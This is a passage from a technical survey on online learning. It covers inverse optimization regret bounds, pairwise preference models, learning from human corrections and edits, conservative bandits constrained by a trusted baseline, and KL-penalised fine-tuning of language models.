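With more than two attributes, the choice of centre matters because the set can become long in some directions and very thin in others. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, studied a learner whose estimate is the axis of the narrowest round cone containing the set. This estimate is the best possible for a single decision based on past data, but over many rounds it can have linear regret, because a mistake can add a lot of regret and still rule out almost none of the set. They then replaced the set with an ellipsoidal cone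 containing it and left the cone unchanged in rounds where the decision was nearly optimal, which gives regret of order d⁴ log T.

*Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021) lowered this to d log T by using the centroid, the set's centre of gravity. Any plane through the centroid leaves at least 37 per cent of the volume on each side, so every mistake removes at least that much. A set about 1/T wide in all d directions has a volume of order T⁻ᵈ, so roughly d log T mistakes are enough to shrink the set until each further mistake adds a loss of about 1/T. The method is slow to compute because each mistake adds a new face to the set. Sakaue and colleagues estimate that it takes at least d⁵T³ operations a round.

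Their own method has the same regret bound, but its cost per round does not depend on T. It uses the *online Newton step*, a form of gradient descent that keeps a matrix of the directions in which it has made mistakes and takes shorter steps along directions it has already tested. The standard guarantee for this method, with C a constant, is

total of r ≤ (C × d log T)/η + η × (total of r²).

Here r lies between 0 and some maximum B, unlike in most online learning problems, where r can be negative because the comparator sometimes does worse than the learner. So r² is at most B × r, and with η = 1/(5B) the last term is at most a fifth of the total on the left. Subtracting it from both sides leaves a bound of order d log T. The method projects its estimate back into the permitted set after each update, which can be the slowest step. Sakaue showed in March 2026 that this projection is unnecessary,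 because the length of the estimate does not affect the recommendation.

### Removing the horizon

A bound of d log T still allows the resident's total losses to grow without limit as T increases. The 2021 cutting-plane paper also gave a bound independent of T, but it was exponential in d log d. In August 2026, Dewasurendra gave the first bound for arbitrary menus that was both independent of T and polynomial in d.

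Dewasurendra's learner takes a weighted vote among many tests. Each test combines a candidate utility with a tolerance, and accepts an option if the candidate rates it close enough to the best on the menu. The learner recommends the option with the most votes. After the principal picks, it deletes every test that rejects the pick and doubles the weight of every test that accepts the pick but rejects the recommendation. The total weight cannot increase, because the recommendation had at least as many votes as the pick.

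At each level of tolerance, some candidate is close enough to the true utility that the learner never deletes its test. That test's weight doubles whenever the learner's loss exceeds a threshold for that level, which limits how often such losses can occur. Up to constants, at most d × j losses can exceed 2^−j. This bound grows only linearly in j, while the size of the losses halves each time j increases by one, so the total loss is of order d for any horizon. However, the number of tests is of order T raised to a multiple of d, which makes the vote impractical unless d is tiny.

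*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieved the same order with only about d² operations a round, not counting the work of finding the best option on the menu. Its learner resembles the Newton step, but scales each addition to its matrix by how much the matrix already covers the direction being added. The proof tracks a quantity that starts at d and falls with every step, which gives a bound on the total squared step length that is independent of T. The corresponding quantity in earlier proofs grows like d log T. Cogentic, an AI system running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the main result with no human input after the initial prompt.

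No learner can do better than order √d. Suppose that nature sets each of d weights to +1/√d or −1/√d by tossing a coin, and that the menu in round i offers +1 or −1 of attribute i and nothing else. Earlier picks say nothing about attribute i, so the learner is wrong half the time. Each mistake costs 2/√d, and the expected total over d rounds is √d. (Sakaue and colleagues state their 2025 lower bound as order d because they let the options grow longer as d increases.)

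*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, September 2026) matched this limit with a bound of order √d for every horizon. Its algorithm uses matrices built from past picks to score every pair of options on the menu according to which of the two the evidence favours. It then recommends an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative scores above the recommendation on average. It does not estimate w\* and recommend the best option under that estimate.

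The algorithm randomises because the scores may not have a winner. Suppose three weight vectors remain equally credible and rank treatments A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the vectors place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so whichever treatment the learner recommends with certainty, another beats it under two of the three vectors. If the learner gives each treatment a probability of one third, no alternative has an advantage.

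The proof also depends on this balance. Whatever the principal picks, a measure of the total weight in the matrices cannot rise, while the share belonging to w\* grows by an amount comparable to the learner's loss. That share cannot exceed the total, so the learner's cumulative loss is bounded.

Sakaue's method can require an enormous number of optimisations per round, and Sakaue left open whether any polynomial-time procedure could achieve √d regret. Gupta and colleagues showed in October that one can, using a deterministic learner that does maximise an estimated utility. They started from the method of Cai and colleagues, in which every addition to the matrix is permanent. Each addition increases the measured distance between the estimate and w\*, so the additions have to be small, which increases regret by a factor of √d. Gupta and colleagues instead cancel an addition once the estimate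 has moved far enough along its direction. This allows larger additions and keeps regret below 13√d.

| Method | Regret, up to constants | Maximises an estimated utility? | Work per round, besides finding the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | Yes | About d |
| Ellipsoidal cones (Besbes and colleagues) | d⁴ log T | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
| Centroid | d log T | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |
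| Newton step (Sakaue and colleagues) | d log T | Yes | About d², plus a projection |
| Weighted vote (Dewasurendra) | d | No | Exponential in d |
| Scaled additions (Cai and colleagues) | d | Yes | About d² |
| Matrix weights (Sakaue) | √d | No | No polynomial bound known |
| Cancelled additions (Gupta and colleagues) | √d | Yes | Polynomial in d and T |

The constants in these guarantees matter in practice. For 100 attributes, 13√d is 130, while the lower bound is 10. Sakaue's constant is 2²¹, which makes the bound about 21 million. The loss in each round is at most 2, so that guarantee adds no information for the first ten million rounds. Gradient descent has the smallest guarantee until about 4,200 rounds, when its bound of 2√T passes 130. A hospital with 100 attributes and 1,000 patients would therefore get no better guarantee from the newest methods than from gradient descent.

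### When the principal makes mistakes

An attending physician sometimes picks a treatment that is not the best by her own standards. Let D be the total value she loses this way. Most of the theory then compares the resident's choices with the attending's actual choices. A useful guarantee against the best available options is not always possible. Sakaue and colleagues give the example of a principal that always picks an option whose attributes are all zero, so the learner learns nothing from its choices.

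Cai and colleagues' bound holds even if a third option was better than both the pick and the resident's recommendation, as long as the pick is at least as good as the recommendation. For arbitrary mistakes, Sakaue and colleagues proved a bound of order d log T + √(D × d log T). Their method runs about log T copies of the Newton step in parallel, each with a different step size, because D is unknown in advance. Sakaue's projection-free method needs only one copy, and its bound also grows with √D.

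In November 2026, Sakaue's *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* removed T, the number of patients, from the bound. Regret is now of order √d + d^(1/4) × √D. If there are d = 16 attributes and the attending loses 0.01 per patient, her total loss D over 10,000 patients is 100, and the bound is 4 + 2 × 10 = 24, up to a constant factor. If her loss per patient stays the same, D grows in proportion to T but √D grows only like √T, so the resident's average shortfall against her tends to zero. The resident ends up about as good as the attending, but may still incur the same losses as the attending does.

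If the weights are known to be non-negative and sum to 1, the bound falls to order log(d + 1) + √(D × log(d + 1)). With 10,000 attributes, log(d + 1) is about 9, while √d is 100.

### Menus of whole items

Many decisions involve choosing a combination of items. For example, the attending might order three tests from a list, where the value of a set of tests is the sum of their weights. Mathematicians call menus of this kind *M-convex*. A menu is M-convex if, for any two options A and B on it and any item i that A contains more of, there is some item j that B contains more of such that replacing one unit of i with one unit of j in A, and doing the reverse in B, gives two options that are also on the menu. Sets of a fixed size have this property, and so do the spanning trees of a network.

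On an M-convex menu, an option is best exactly when no single permitted swap would improve it. If the attending orders a blood test, a scan and a biopsy but not an X-ray, each of the three must be worth at least as much to her as the X-ray. The resident therefore only has to learn how the attending ranks the items, not how much each is worth.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds* gives a simple algorithm that records every such pair and recommends according to any ranking that agrees with them all. Each mistake reveals at least one new pair, so with ten items there can be at most 45 mistakes. A version that uses a centre of gravity reduces regret from order d² to order d log d. The d log d bound is no worse than the √d bound for general menus, because the two results measure menu size differently. On the scale used for M-convex menus, the lower bound is order d.

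The recorded pairs also help detect corrupted feedback. If the records place X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, at least one pick was wrong, and the algorithm discards its records and starts again. If the principal's picks are wrong in at most C rounds, regret is of order (C + 1) × d log d, and the learner does not need to know C.

A learner whose total regret is limited could still make mistakes forever, if they keep getting smaller. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proved that the mistakes do stop when menus come from integer programs of bounded size with a single best option each time. In that case, some weight vector ranks every correct option above its rivals by a fixed margin. The learner updates its estimate only after a mistake, and the margin limits the number of updates. For the Newton step, regret is of order d² times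 a factor that depends on the range of the integers. For general menus, Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya had shown that regret stays bounded if the best option always has a clear lead, but their bound grows with the inverse square of that lead.

### Shortlists and comparisons

So far the principal has considered the whole menu. The 2021 cutting-plane paper also studies a learner that offers a shortlist of L options and learns which of those the principal prefers. The learner's choice of shortlist determines what it finds out, so it again needs to explore. With A options on the full menu, its regret is of order A/(L − 1) × d log T. For a menu of 1,000 options, the factor A/(L − 1) is 1,000 with a shortlist of two and 100 with a shortlist of eleven. If the number of options is exponential in d, in some cases every learner with a shortlist of two has regret that is either exponential in d or linear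 in T.

A shortlist of two is a pairwise comparison. People who make the same comparison repeatedly do not always give the same answer, and the usual way to allow for this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If option a has utility u(a) and option b has utility u(b), then

probability of preferring a to b = 1 / (1 + exp(u(b) − u(a))).

A difference of 1 in utility gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a difference of 0.1 gives 52.5 per cent. Inconsistent answers therefore help the resident estimate the size of the difference. If the attending prefers a to b in 73 per cent of comparisons, the model implies a difference of 1, but if she always prefers a, the resident cannot tell by how much.

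The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on this difference. Suppose the resident knows the size of the difference but not which option is better. The KL divergence from the bank example then gives expected evidence of 1,000 to 1 after about 15 comparisons if the difference is 1, and after about 1,400 if it is 0.1. The hardest comparisons to settle are also those where a wrong answer matters least. But if the attending has to accept one of the two options each time, repeated comparisons make some real decisions worse, and a principal may require that neither option be much worse than a rule it already trusts.

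Comparisons still leave part of the utility undetermined. Adding the same amount to u(a) and u(b) doesn't affect the predicted choice, which depends only on their difference. The scale of the utility also depends on how noisy the answers are, so a careless person with strong preferences can produce the same answers as a careful person with weak ones. The model gives each option a single score, which may not suit a group. If equal numbers of doctors rank three treatments ABC, BCA and CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities.

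### Corrections and edits

People often give feedback by correcting what a machine has done. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analyse 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. Each record contains the robot's planned path, when the person intervened, and the path the person gave it instead. Wang and Fitzgerald treat the corrected path as better than the one it replaced, but not as the best possible path. The person had to start from wherever the robot had stopped, and may have wanted only an acceptable recovery.

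The timing of a correction also carries information. Wang and Fitzgerald try assuming either that the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour fell steadily before the correction, or that it rose to a peak and then dropped. They use each assumption to compare pairs of moments along the path, then fit a value function to the comparisons with a model similar to Bradley–Terry but based on the normal distribution. The comparisons between corrected and planned paths worked especially well for inferring the person's goal, and the comparisons from before the intervention worked well for predicting when a correction would come. A combination did well on both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. These tasks are indirect tests, since nobody can observe the person's values. The decision to intervene is also subjective and does not always match whether the robot is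 failing.

Edits to a draft raise a similar problem of interpretation. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, consider a language model that drafts a text, such as an email, which the user then revises. They describe three ways to learn from the revision:

- **As a demonstration.** The model learns to produce the revised text. This works badly if the user improved the draft only partly and left it far from ideal.
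- **As a comparison.** The model learns that the revised text is better than the draft, without assuming that it is the best possible.
- **As a cost.** The model learns to write drafts that need fewer changes. But the number of changes may not reflect their importance. Correcting one digit in a drug dose counts for no more than fixing a typing error.

Misra and colleagues justify the comparison method by making an assumption about how users edit. Suppose the rule that is best after a penalty for departing from the original model is three times as likely to produce text y′ as text y. They assume users are then three times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y, so the edits follow the Bradley–Terry model. Misra and colleagues also assume that users have at least a small chance of turning any draft into the ideal text, which may be optimistic for long documents.

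None of the three methods is best for every user, so Misra and colleagues train a separate version of the model with each method, plus one that combines demonstrations and comparisons. During use, they choose among the versions with an upper confidence bound procedure that aims to minimize how much users edit. In tests on two writing tasks with simulated users, this approach did better across a range of settings than any method that relied on one kind of feedback, and it adapted when the test users edited differently from those in the training data.

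## Keeping total performance close to a trusted rule

The exploration procedures described earlier limit total regret, but they allow heavy losses in the first rounds. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with Zonlex, a fictional company whose revenue depends on clicks on its website. Its engineers have improved the landing page for years, and the manager suspects that a different page would earn more. But Zonlex needs steady cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. A standard learning procedure would try every alternative page many times at the start, when it has the least data on them.

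The existing page is Zonlex's *baseline rule*, a trusted rule whose total performance the learner must nearly match. Let μ₀ be its expected reward per round, and let α be the share of that reward the company is willing to risk. The *conservative constraint* requires that, at every round t up to the horizon,

(total expected reward of the actions chosen so far) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The *budget* is the left side of the constraint minus the right side, and the constraint holds as long as the budget is never negative. Playing the baseline for one round adds αμ₀ to the budget. An action with expected reward μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀, so the budget shrinks only if μ is less than the required fraction of the baseline's expected reward. The constraint limits how much reward the learner may lose but, unlike a KL penalty, does not penalize it for acting differently from the baseline.

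### Conservative UCB

The learner cannot compute its budget exactly, because it does not know the expected rewards of the new actions. Wu and colleagues' procedure, Conservative UCB, works with a pessimistic estimate instead. It adds a safety test to the upper confidence bound procedure and repeats four steps in every round:

1. For each new action, calculate the upper confidence bound as before, and subtract the same margin from the average to get a lower bound. Rewards have non-negative means, so a lower bound below zero becomes zero. The baseline's reward is known, so both its bounds are μ₀.
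2. Choose the action with the highest upper bound as the candidate.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after playing the candidate if every action, past and present, were worth only its current lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, play the candidate. Otherwise, play the baseline.

Suppose α = 0.1 and the baseline earns 0.5 a round. The learner must then average at least 0.45, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget. The lower bound on an untried action's reward is 0, so trying one uses 0.45 of the budget. The learner therefore plays the baseline nine times and makes its first trial in round 10.

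One trial gives little information about the new action, so its lower bound stays at zero and the learner has to play the baseline for another nine rounds. Suppose there is only one new action, its average reward is always 0.6, and the learner accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false bound. With the simplest margin that Wu and colleagues offer, the lower bound stays at zero for about the first 100 trials, which take 1,000 rounds. As the bound rises, so does the value credited to all the earlier trials, and the learner needs fewer baseline rounds between trials. It stops using the baseline at around round 2,300, after about 1,600 baseline rounds. Each of these earned an average of 0.1 less than the new action would have, for a total loss of about 160. The learner was never at risk of breaking the constraint, because each trial added an average of 0.15 to the budget.

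### The price of the constraint

A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, saves the whole budget before exploring. If an unconstrained procedure guarantees a regret of at most R over the horizon, the learner plays the baseline for R/(αμ₀) rounds and then runs that procedure without further checks. With the figures above, if R is 200 over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays the baseline for the first 4,000. If R grows like √T, it rises to 2,000 over a million rounds, and the learner plays the baseline for the first 40,000.

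With K new actions, and L standing for a factor that grows at most logarithmically with T, the two guarantees are of order:

- **BudgetFirst:** √(KTL) / (αμ₀)
- **Conservative UCB:** √(KTL) + KL / (αμ₀)

BudgetFirst multiplies the main term by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds a term that hardly grows with the horizon. This term is even smaller if the baseline is close to optimal, because playing it then adds little regret, or if most of the new actions are so poor that the learner soon discards them.

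No procedure can avoid the added term entirely. Wu and colleagues prove that, if the horizon is long enough, any learner that respects the constraint has a regret for some set of rewards of at least

√(KT)/7.2 or K/(51αμ₀), whichever is larger.

With four new actions, 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, these figures are 28 and 1.6, so the constraint adds almost nothing to the unavoidable regret. If α is 0.001, the second figure rises to 155 and the constraint becomes the main obstacle to low regret. The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so requiring it in every round does not worsen the best achievable order of regret. But in simulations, a procedure that only had to meet the constraint at the end did much better, because it could explore immediately.

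The guarantee concerns expected rewards and holds with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. Zonlex's actual takings could still fall more than 10 per cent short through bad luck. Wu and colleagues also analyse a version that constrains actual rewards and makes no assumption about how the new actions' rewards arise. In that version the added term is of order KL²/(αμ₀)², so the factor of 20 becomes 400. They leave open whether the term has to be this large. If μ₀ is unknown, the learner estimates it with another confidence interval, and its regret keeps the same order.

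The term αμ₀ in the denominator is a problem when the baseline earns little. The bank in the earlier example might trust the rule of refusing everyone, which earns nothing. Ten per cent of those earnings is zero, so the bank never builds up a budget. It cannot lend to anyone who might belong to the risky group, and so it cannot run the short test that would have saved it hundreds of units. If the bank's accounts also included a fixed income of 1 unit a round, the same 10 per cent rule would let it risk 0.1 a round, although nothing about its loans had changed. The fraction α is therefore meaningful only if the principal has a reason for choosing a particular zero point for earnings.

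### Contexts and checkpoints

A hospital's trusted protocol prescribes different treatments to different patients, so its expected reward varies from round to round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each combination of patient and treatment by d features and assumes that its expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown, but the data narrow them down to a *confidence set*.

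Their procedure, CLUCB, first picks the treatment that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then adds up the features of this candidate and all its past exploratory treatments, and finds the weights in the set that give the lowest total reward. It adds to this total the known rewards from rounds when it followed the protocol. If the sum is at least 1 − α times what the protocol would have earned over all rounds, it prescribes the candidate. Otherwise, it follows the protocol.

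Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB falls back on the protocol only a limited number of times, however many patients it treats. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit grows with the square of the number of features. They assume that the protocol's expected reward always stays above a fixed positive level, which rules out the bank's difficulty.

In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues found that both Conservative UCB and CLUCB are too cautious in practice. When they gave Conservative UCB the exact budget in a simulation, instead of the pessimistic estimate, its regret was almost as low as without any constraint. Most of the extra regret therefore came from loose lower bounds, as in the example with 1,600 baseline rounds.

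Their procedure, CLUCB2, makes two changes to CLUCB. First, it measures past performance by the total reward received, minus a single margin for luck, instead of adding up a pessimistic value for every action. With 25 unrelated actions that the learner has tried equally often, the separate margins add up to about five times the single one. With only one new action, this change brings no clear gain. Second, if the most promising action fails the safety test, CLUCB2 looks for the most promising action that passes instead of going straight to the baseline. It uses the baseline only if no passing action looks better. The guarantee has the same order as CLUCB's, but CLUCB2 had lower regret in experiments on synthetic and real data.

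Garcelon and colleagues also study a looser constraint that applies only at set checkpoints, since a manager may look at the figures every few days. If the first checkpoint comes after 100 rounds, a learner with a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.1 could start with ten rounds of an action that earns nothing, provided it plays the baseline in the other 90. The principal's total reward may therefore fall well below the required fraction between checkpoints. As checkpoints become rarer, the guaranteed regret approaches that of unconstrained learning.

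### A limit on every single round

A cumulative constraint protects the principal's total but not each individual case. In the example, nine patients receive the trusted treatment and the tenth may receive one that does nothing. The budget can also move between groups, so a hospital could build it up on younger patients and use it on older ones. This may be acceptable for Zonlex, which cares only about revenue, but the tenth patient doesn't benefit from the good results of the first nine.

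The stricter alternative requires the expected reward in each round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. If the baseline's expected reward is 0.5 and α = 0.1, every action must have an expected reward of at least 0.45. The learner then can't try an action whose expected reward might be zero, however much extra reward it earned in earlier rounds.

Exploration is still possible if the learner can change an action slightly, as with a dose or a power setting. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, start with the baseline action and mix in a small amount of random noise:

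action = (1 − ρ) × baseline action + ρ × random action.

If the reward is linear in the action and the random part could be worth as little as 0, the mixture is worth at least (1 − ρ) × 0.5, which meets the limit of 0.45 as long as ρ is at most 0.1. If the random part could be worth as little as −0.5, ρ must be at most 0.05. A small ρ changes the reward only slightly, so the learner needs more rounds to learn from it.

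Lin and Moothedath reduce this loss by learning several related tasks at once, assuming that the tasks depend on the same few hidden features. After a first period of safe noise, their learner estimates these features and then chooses the actions that look best. The safety argument requires the estimates to be accurate by then. The analysis also assumes that action features are normally distributed in every period, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive once the learner chooses its own actions. The method does not help a doctor who must choose between two distinct operations, because she cannot perform nine tenths of one and one tenth of the other.

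### When the principal only compares

All these safety tests require knowing how much utility each action yields, which a principal that only compares pairs of options does not reveal. Bradley–Terry comparisons do not determine the zero point of utility, so "90 per cent of the baseline's utility" has no fixed meaning.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that this can make CLUCB's test fail even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly. In the paper's example, each round has two options, with utilities between 0.5 and 0.725 if α is 0.1. The baseline always picks the worse option, so every pair the learner could show is safe. But comparisons reveal only differences, so the learner's confidence set always allows new options' utilities to be 0.5 lower. Each exploratory pair therefore counts for at most 0.225 in the test, while the target is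 at least 0.45 a round. The learner has to use the baseline in at least 45 per cent of rounds, however much data it collects, and its regret is linear.

CLUCB's original test fails on this example, but Deb and colleagues note that a test based on differences from the known baseline could work. Their own solution gives each option a *score*, its probability of beating the best option available in that round. The best option has a score of one half, and an option whose utility is 1 lower has a score of 0.27. Scores depend only on differences in utility, so the learner can bound them from comparisons. The constraint requires the total score of the better option in each displayed pair to stay above (1 − α) times the baseline's total score.

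Falling back on the baseline raises a second problem. An ordinary conservative learner plays the baseline while it rebuilds its budget. The direct equivalent here is to show the principal two copies of the baseline, but the principal's answer is then random and contains no information, so the learner would stop learning whenever its uncertainty forced it to fall back.

Deb and colleagues' procedure, MaxInP-BC, pairs the baseline with a different option instead. From the options that might still be the best, it picks the one whose comparison with the baseline is most uncertain. Any pair that includes the baseline is safe, because the constraint counts only the better option in a pair. The comparison also has at least half the uncertainty of the pair the learner would otherwise have shown, so the learner still gains information that will help it pass later tests.

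The budget works much as before. Suppose α is 0.05 and the baseline's score is 0.27. Each fallback adds 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.013, to the budget. If the learner can show that a pair's average utility is within c of the best option's, the better option's score is at least 1/2 − c/4. For c = 1.5, this bound is 0.125, about 0.13 below the required 0.256, so the learner needs about ten fallbacks to make up the shortfall from that pair. Once c is below about 0.98, exploration no longer uses any budget.

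When utilities are linear in d features, the regret of MaxInP-BC is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that does not depend on T but grows with 1/α². Halving the permitted loss can therefore quadruple that term.

Deb and colleagues tested the procedure on 50 simulated problems over 10,000 rounds, with 50 options per round and α = 0.05. About 14 per cent of the options were better than the baseline. The *safety ratio*, the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, had to stay above 0.95.

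| Procedure | Lowest safety ratio | Regret relative to the unconstrained learner |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (MaxInP) | 0.839 | 1 |
| Conservative (MaxInP-BC) | 0.991 | 1.39 |
| Baseline only | 1 | About 4.9 |

The unconstrained learner was below the limit for roughly the first 100 rounds. In a second experiment, Deb and colleagues used a procedure for more general utility functions, with α = 0.02. The procedure's safety ratio never fell below 1.014, but its regret was 2.69 times that of its unconstrained counterpart.

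These ratios are averages over the 50 problems, so they could hide a violation in a single run. Deb and colleagues also made the learners' confidence margins much narrower than the theory requires, in this case multiplying the conservative learner's margins by 0.05, so the experiments test a less cautious procedure than the one with the proven guarantee. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the baseline's score in each round, or at least bounds on it, even though the score depends on how good the best option is.

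Counting only the better option suits a search engine, whose user can ignore the worse result, but it does not protect a patient who may receive either of the two treatments being compared. Deb and colleagues leave to future work a version that applies the limit to every displayed pair, but that alone would not limit how bad the second option can be.

### Limiting the total loss

A fractional constraint lets the learner's loss against the baseline grow with time. If the baseline earns 0.5 a round and α is 0.1, the learner may be 50 behind after 1,000 rounds and 50,000 behind after a million. Conservative UCB would usually lose much less, because its regret against the best action also limits its loss against the baseline. But that limit still grows like √T over T rounds, and a principal with a good baseline may want a stricter one.

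The alternative is to limit the *regret to the baseline*, the total shortfall against it, to a constant or a logarithm of T. The learner could achieve this by always following the baseline, so the difficulty is doing it while still learning. Eyal Even-Dar and colleagues proved in 2008 that if a learner's regret to the best action is always of order √T, then its regret to the average of all actions is also of order √T in some cases. Algorithms that keep regret to a baseline smaller than this have extra logarithmic factors in their regret to the best action.

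*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm of this kind called COMPASS-Hedge. Its regret to the baseline is of order log² T, and it needs no advance knowledge of the horizon or of whether the payoffs follow a fixed distribution. But it requires *full information*, meaning that the learner sees what every action would have earned. An investor has this information because share prices are public, but a bank does not see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In a test on daily S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2024, COMPASS-Hedge stayed close to an index fund, while two standard algorithms fell well behind it.

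In October 2026, the same three researchers extended the approach to partial information in *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026). Their algorithm, DUET, applies to actions with several components, such as the roads in a route. The learner sees the loss on each component it used, but not on the others.

Both algorithms follow the baseline with some probability and a learning procedure otherwise, and they let the learning procedure take over only after its performance justifies it. DUET uses two tests, both based on an allowance for the learning procedure's regret relative to the best action. If the regret exceeds the allowance, DUET doubles the allowance and resets the learning procedure's weight to a small value. If the regret is within the allowance but the baseline has fallen behind the best action by more than four times the allowance, DUET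 doubles the learning procedure's weight.

Suppose that no action can lose more than 1 in a round and that the allowance is 8. The weight starts at 1/8 and can rise to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The amount at risk is the weight times the allowance, which gives 1, 2, 4 and 8. Before each increase, the mixture must have beaten the baseline by at least three times the current amount at risk, measured by estimated losses. After the last increase, it can fall behind by at most twice the amount at risk. If the process stops at a weight of 1/2, DUET has gained at least 3 + 6 = 9 and lost at most 8. The worst case is stopping at the first weight, with a loss of 2. DUET doubles the allowance only about log T times, so its total expected loss against the baseline is also of order log T.

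For example, suppose that each action has a single component, the baseline chooses each action at least 10 per cent of the time, and the baseline reward is 0.5 per round. DUET's bound on expected regret to the baseline is then 42 after 10,000 rounds and 56 after a million, whereas a 10 per cent constraint would permit a loss of 50,000 after a million. However, the constraint permits a smaller loss than DUET's bound for roughly the first 680 rounds. It can also hold with high probability throughout a run, while DUET's bound applies to the average loss over possible runs at each fixed horizon, so a single run could lose more.

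DUET's guarantee for learning is much weaker in practice than its guarantee of staying close to the trusted rule, which a designer can rely on. Its bound on regret relative to the best action is of order √T times roughly the cube of log T. In the example with three actions and a million rounds, that bound is about 100 times the largest possible regret, even if its unspecified constant is 1. The learning guarantee therefore matters only over extremely long horizons.

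Hu and colleagues compare these algorithms with two earlier ones:

| Algorithm | Feedback | What the baseline must sometimes use | Regret to the baseline | Must know the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues (2008) | Payoffs of all actions | No requirement | Constant | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues (2025) | Payoff of the chosen action | Every action | Constant | Yes |
| COMPASS-Hedge | Payoffs of all actions | No requirement | log² T | No |
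| DUET | Loss on each component used | Every component | log T | No |

The third column lists the *coverage* requirement. With partial information, the baseline itself has to do some of the exploration. DUET does not require the baseline to use every combination. For example, a baseline that alternates at random between routes using roads 1 and 2 and routes using roads 2 and 3 covers all three roads, so DUET can estimate the value of combining roads 1 and 3.

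Hu and colleagues prove that a learner with partial information cannot generally do without coverage. Suppose the baseline always takes the same action, and a second action is either better or worse by 0.0045. If the learner's expected total loss relative to the baseline must never exceed 10, it can try the second action only about 2,200 times on average when that action is worse. That is too few trials to tell reliably whether the action is better or worse, so the learner will often keep following the baseline when the second action is better, and its regret then grows in proportion to T. If the permitted loss is of order log T, regret relative to the best action can be as high as order T/log T. A bank whose trusted rule refuses everyone has this problem, and would have to accept a larger loss or start from a rule that already makes some loans to each group.

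## Penalising departures from a reference rule

A reward budget lets the decision-maker act very differently from a trusted rule as long as its total reward stays high enough. This is a weakness if the principal values the rule for reasons that the measured reward leaves out. The main example in this literature is the fine-tuning of language models, where the context is a prompt, the action is the model's response, and the reference rule is the model before fine-tuning. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, note that training for reward often weakens abilities the model already had. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model.

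### The objective and its solution

For a single context, let r(a) be the expected reward of action a and ρ(a) its probability under the reference rule. The penalised score introduced earlier is then

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − (1/η) Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / ρ(a) ].

The second sum is the KL divergence, so a smaller η means a heavier penalty. As noted earlier, the best rule reweights the reference probabilities by exp(η × reward):

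π\*(a) = ρ(a) exp(η r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(a) exp(η r(a)).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = (1/η) × [ log(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + log Z ]. If we substitute this for r(a) in the score, the reference probabilities cancel and

J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π\*).

Only the last term depends on π. It is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the unique best rule, and any other rule falls short of it by exactly KL(π ‖ π\*)/η.

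Suppose the reference rule takes the first of two actions with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0.2 and 0.8. The reference rule earns 0.26 on average. The best penalised rule depends on η as follows:

| η | Probability of the second action | Expected reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
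| 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Adding the same amount to both rewards would leave these probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both weights by the same factor. The penalty, unlike a fractional budget, therefore doesn't need a meaningful zero point for rewards. It still depends on the unit of reward, because doubling both rewards changes the best rule exactly as doubling η would.

### Why small errors cost less

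A learner that does not know the rewards can follow the best rule for its current estimates. In the example with η = 5, suppose it overestimates the second reward by 0.1. It then takes the second action with probability 0.79 instead of 0.69, and its score is 0.0046 below the best. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts this loss to 0.0012, about a quarter, because the score is flat near its peak. For small errors, the loss is roughly η/2 times the variance of the errors across actions, with each action weighted by how often the best rule takes it.

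Without a penalty, the learner takes whichever action looks best, so a tiny error can switch it entirely from one action to another. If the error is just larger than the difference between two rewards, the learner may lose that whole difference. The worst-case loss is therefore proportional to the error.

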